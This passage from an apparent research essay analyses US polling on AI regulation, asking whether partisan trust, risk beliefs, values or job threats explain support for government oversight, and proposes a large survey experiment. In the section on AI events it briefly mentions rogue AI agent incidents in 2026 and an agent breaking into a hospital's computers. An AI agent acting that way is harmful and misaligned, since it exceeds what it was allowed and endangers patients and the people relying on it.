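| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
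|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats and Republicans each trusted the government more when their own party held the presidency, and Democrats' trust changed about twice as much as Republicans'. Most of this change doesn't show in the national average, which rose only from 62% to 67%.

Trust in companies also shifted along party lines, but that shift probably began earlier. Tech Brew's *US adults aren't sure if they trust the AI industry* reports an April 2023 Morning Consult survey in which 47% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans trusted AI companies to do the right thing. By 2024, while Biden was still in office, the parties were level on Pew's question.

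Relative trust shifted among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans. In 2024, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government was ten points higher than the share who lacked confidence in companies, and in 2026 it was eight points higher. Among Democrats, it was five points lower in 2024 and nine points higher in 2026. If relative trust determines preferences, Democrats should have moved away from government control of AI and Republicans should have stayed roughly where they were. If only trust in companies matters, Republicans should have wanted less regulation and Democrats more.

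### Preferences before and after January 2025

The best comparison of preferences comes from the University of Maryland, which briefs people on a proposal, shows them arguments for and against it, and then asks whether they favor it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questioned 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put six of the same proposals to 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. These are the shares in favor:

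| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-approved tests before release, for AI that makes important decisions about people | 76% → 84% | 88% → 81% |
| Government power to audit such AI when it is already in use | 74% → 82% | 82% → 78% |
| Companies must tell the government how they trained their AI, on request | 67% → 77% | 81% → 76% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 83% → 83% | 85% → 81% |
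| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% → 83% | 86% → 78% |
| International treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 77% → 75% | 85% → 77% |

Republicans' support for the first three proposals, which let officials inspect AI companies, rose by about nine points on average once their own party ran the government. Their support for the other three didn't rise. At first sight, this looks like good evidence that trust shapes the preference.

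Lost trust in the government explains the Democrats' answers less well. Their support fell by about five points for the three inspection powers and about seven points for the other proposals. If it had fallen because they no longer trusted the government, it should have fallen most for the inspection powers.

The increase in Republican support is also too large for trust alone to explain. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence in the government fell by nine points, and support for the inspection powers rose by about as much. For trust to explain the whole increase, nearly every Republican who gained confidence would have had to switch from opposing these powers to favoring them. But about three-quarters of Republicans already favored the tests and the audits in 2024, so most of those who gained confidence probably did too.

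Differences between the samples may account for some of the change. The first survey covered registered voters from one supplier, while the second covered all adults from several online panels. Chance alone could also shift each party's 2025 figures by about four points. In 2025, supporters of both parties found all five objections to pre-release testing more convincing than in 2024. The share of Republicans convinced that testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power rose from 68% to 73%, which would be odd if Republicans had become more comfortable with federal power.

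The results by place don't match the results by party either. Support for pre-release testing went from 79% to 74% in the most Republican areas and from 84% to 85% in the most Democratic ones. The two surveys drew these categories differently, so the comparison is rough. But the mismatch raises the possibility that different people now call themselves Republicans, rather than that Republicans changed their opinions.

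### Do people take their views on AI from their party?

Republicans don't seem to have followed their leaders on regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan, released shortly before the 2025 survey, recommended against regulating AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. More than three-quarters of Republicans still backed each of the three inspection powers.

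One reason may be that the parties' positions on AI are unclear to many voters, who therefore can't easily copy them. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share giving that answer for any policy in the survey. The figure was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans.

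Later polls use different questions, so they can't show change, but they do show how the parties compare now:

- Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI.
- In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted "significant" regulation.
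- The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

Democrats therefore have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, yet in two of these three polls they want it to regulate more. Perhaps they are thinking of a future government, or of officials other than the president. In a Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 24% of voters chose Congress, 26% the states and 11% the president. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to name the government (33% to 29%), even though they trust it less.

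Fear explains the current difference between the parties better than trust does. Fortune reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. But fear doesn't explain how preferences changed in the Maryland surveys. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell by nine points to 50%. If fear had driven the change in preferences, support for inspection should have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans.

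### International control and the change of government

Democrats trust foreign regulators more than Republicans do and want more cooperation with other countries. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

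Democrats already favored international control of AI under Biden, so their support did not begin with distrust of Trump's government. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey of February 2024, 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans wanted a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, at a time when Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in their own government. Democrats' support for the weapons treaty then fell as they lost that confidence, the reverse of what compensation theory predicts. Supporters of the two parties probably see the world differently in general, and that difference could shape both whom they trust and how far they want to cooperate with other countries.

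### Values

Individualists have a reason to distrust the government and a separate reason to oppose its rules for AI. Individualism could therefore link trust to the wish for regulation although neither affects the other, just as liking or disliking AI could. If it correlated at −0.4 with both, they would correlate with each other at 0.16, which happens to match the coefficient that Bullock and colleagues found for trust in government after holding risk beliefs constant. (Their regression did hold political orientation constant, which removes some of the influence of values but probably not all of it.)

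In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) measured four values among 3,524 US adults in May 2021: individualism, egalitarianism (wanting more equality between groups), risk aversion and techno-skepticism. Respondents were also asked whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it, whether it needs careful management, and whether the government should regulate it.

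O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model in which values and demographic traits affect perceived benefits, and all of these affect support for using and governing AI. When they removed the effects of values, the share of variation the model explained fell from 20% to 8% for support for government regulation, and from 24% to 9% for support for careful management. For support for using AI, it barely changed (47% to 46%). When they instead removed the effects of perceived benefits on support, the model still explained 19% of the variation in support for regulation.

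Values therefore seem to matter a lot for how people want AI to be governed, while expected benefits matter mainly for whether they want to use it. For example, older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of both using AI and government regulation, so disliking the technology didn't make them want the state to control it.

The study can't show how much of the link between trust and preferences is due to values, because its model doesn't include institutional trust as a separate measure. One of the values in the model, techno-skepticism, also looks a lot like distrust of companies. One statement used to measure it was that new technologies are "more about making profits rather than making peoples' lives better", and someone who agrees with that presumably doesn't trust AI companies much. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also caution that models with other causal directions could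 fit the data equally well, which is also a weakness of Siegrist's model of gene technology.

### Self-interest and an experiment on jobs

People might also want AI regulated because it threatens their work. A translator who expects to lose her job to a chatbot could come to distrust the company that makes it and also demand regulation. The threat to her job would then have caused both, and her distrust would not be the reason for her demand.

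Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of such threats with a survey experiment. Some people read about how technology would affect routine jobs, others read about its effect on white-collar jobs, and a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected both kinds of news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job was at risk. On average the news made only a modest difference, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had expected.

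The experiment randomly assigned participants to read different news, so the groups were alike on average in party, values and prior trust. Unlike in the correlations discussed so far, these factors can't explain a difference between the groups afterward. The experiment shows that information can change preferences, but it doesn't show that trust can, because the news was about jobs rather than the conduct of a company or a government.

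Self-interest doesn't fit all the survey evidence either. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' data, people with high incomes or analytical jobs expected to gain more from AI themselves, yet they were more likely to want the government to regulate it.

An equivalent experiment on trust would give people news about an institution's behavior and then ask who should control AI. Zhang's chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* lists the effect of institutional reputation on trust in AI as one of three directions for future research. The closest experiment on an older technology, by Slovic and colleagues, tested how news about a nuclear power plant affects trust, but not how it affects who people want in charge.

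### What AI events changed

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials backed government regulation, though a smaller share than among Democrats. Biden was president throughout, and Republican officials are unlikely to have come to trust his government more over that year. Growing awareness of what AI could do is a better explanation, which favors the view that beliefs about risk determine whether people want regulation.

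The incidents with rogue AI agents in 2026 seem to have changed less. In February, before most of them, Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought it was developing too fast. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while the AP-NORC answers add up to nearly 100% without such an option. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%, so the September figure gives no sign that alarm grew. The incidents may still have made people who were already worried more worried, but neither question would show this.

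Even a large change after an incident would be hard to interpret. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, people learn that AI is dangerous and that its maker was careless. The same news report lowers their trust in the company, raises their fear and may make them want more regulation.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could separate these effects by giving people news about an institution's conduct that has nothing to do with the dangers of AI. They would recruit several thousand American adults and first measure their trust in the federal government and AI companies, their risk beliefs, their values and their party. A week or two later, they would show each person a combination of three true reports, with a coin toss deciding whether the person sees each one:

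- an AI company overcharged its customers and hid it
- a federal agency wasted money and misled Congress about it
- experts describe a serious danger from AI, without blaming anyone

Everyone would then read the same rule, such as one requiring developers to get a license before releasing a powerful model. They would choose whether a federal agency, an industry body, an independent board, or the agency and the industry jointly should enforce it. They would also rate how strict the rule should be and answer the trust and risk questions again. A second interview a month later would show whether any effects last.

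The study would have to be large. Suppose the company report lowers trust in companies by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust changes the preference by 0.2. The preference then shifts by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, the number of people needed in each of the two groups is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 4,400

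The experiment would need about 8,800 people in total, since everyone either sees the company report or doesn't, and the same people can be used to test the other two reports. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment was larger. If preferences do shift by 0.06, dividing that by the 0.3 change in trust gives 0.2, the effect of trust. This assumes the report affected preferences only through trust, so the researchers would have to check that it didn't also make AI seem more dangerous.

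| Result | What it favors |
|---|---|
| The company report moves people toward the federal agency, and the agency report moves them away from it | Relative trust decides |
| The company report moves people toward the federal agency, but the agency report has no effect | Only trust in companies matters |
| The danger report moves people toward the federal agency, and the other two change trust but not choices | Beliefs about risk decide |
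| People who read both conduct reports turn to the independent board or joint approval by more than the two separate effects add up to | People who distrust both sides want independent or shared control |

The last result would be the hardest to detect. A study would need about four times as many people, or roughly 35,000, to detect an extra effect of 0.06 from reading both reports.

To test the role of party, the researchers should interview the same people in the fall of 2028 and again in the spring of 2029, after the next presidential inauguration. For any one person, the regression model then becomes

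change in preference = b1 × change in trust in government + b2 × change in trust in companies + b3 × change in risk beliefs + other changes

Comparing the same people's answers at two dates removes the influence of their values and upbringing, if these affect the preference equally at both dates. It doesn't remove the influence of what party leaders say about AI, which may change along with the presidency. The fairest comparison is therefore between members of the same party whose trust changed by different amounts. If the Democrats who gained the most trust in a new Democratic government also moved furthest toward supporting a federal license, trust would probably explain part of the shift. If all Democrats moved equally, regardless of how their trust changed, party would be the better explanation. If their trust rose but their preferences didn't change, their answers about trusting the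 government with AI would mostly reflect whom they voted for.
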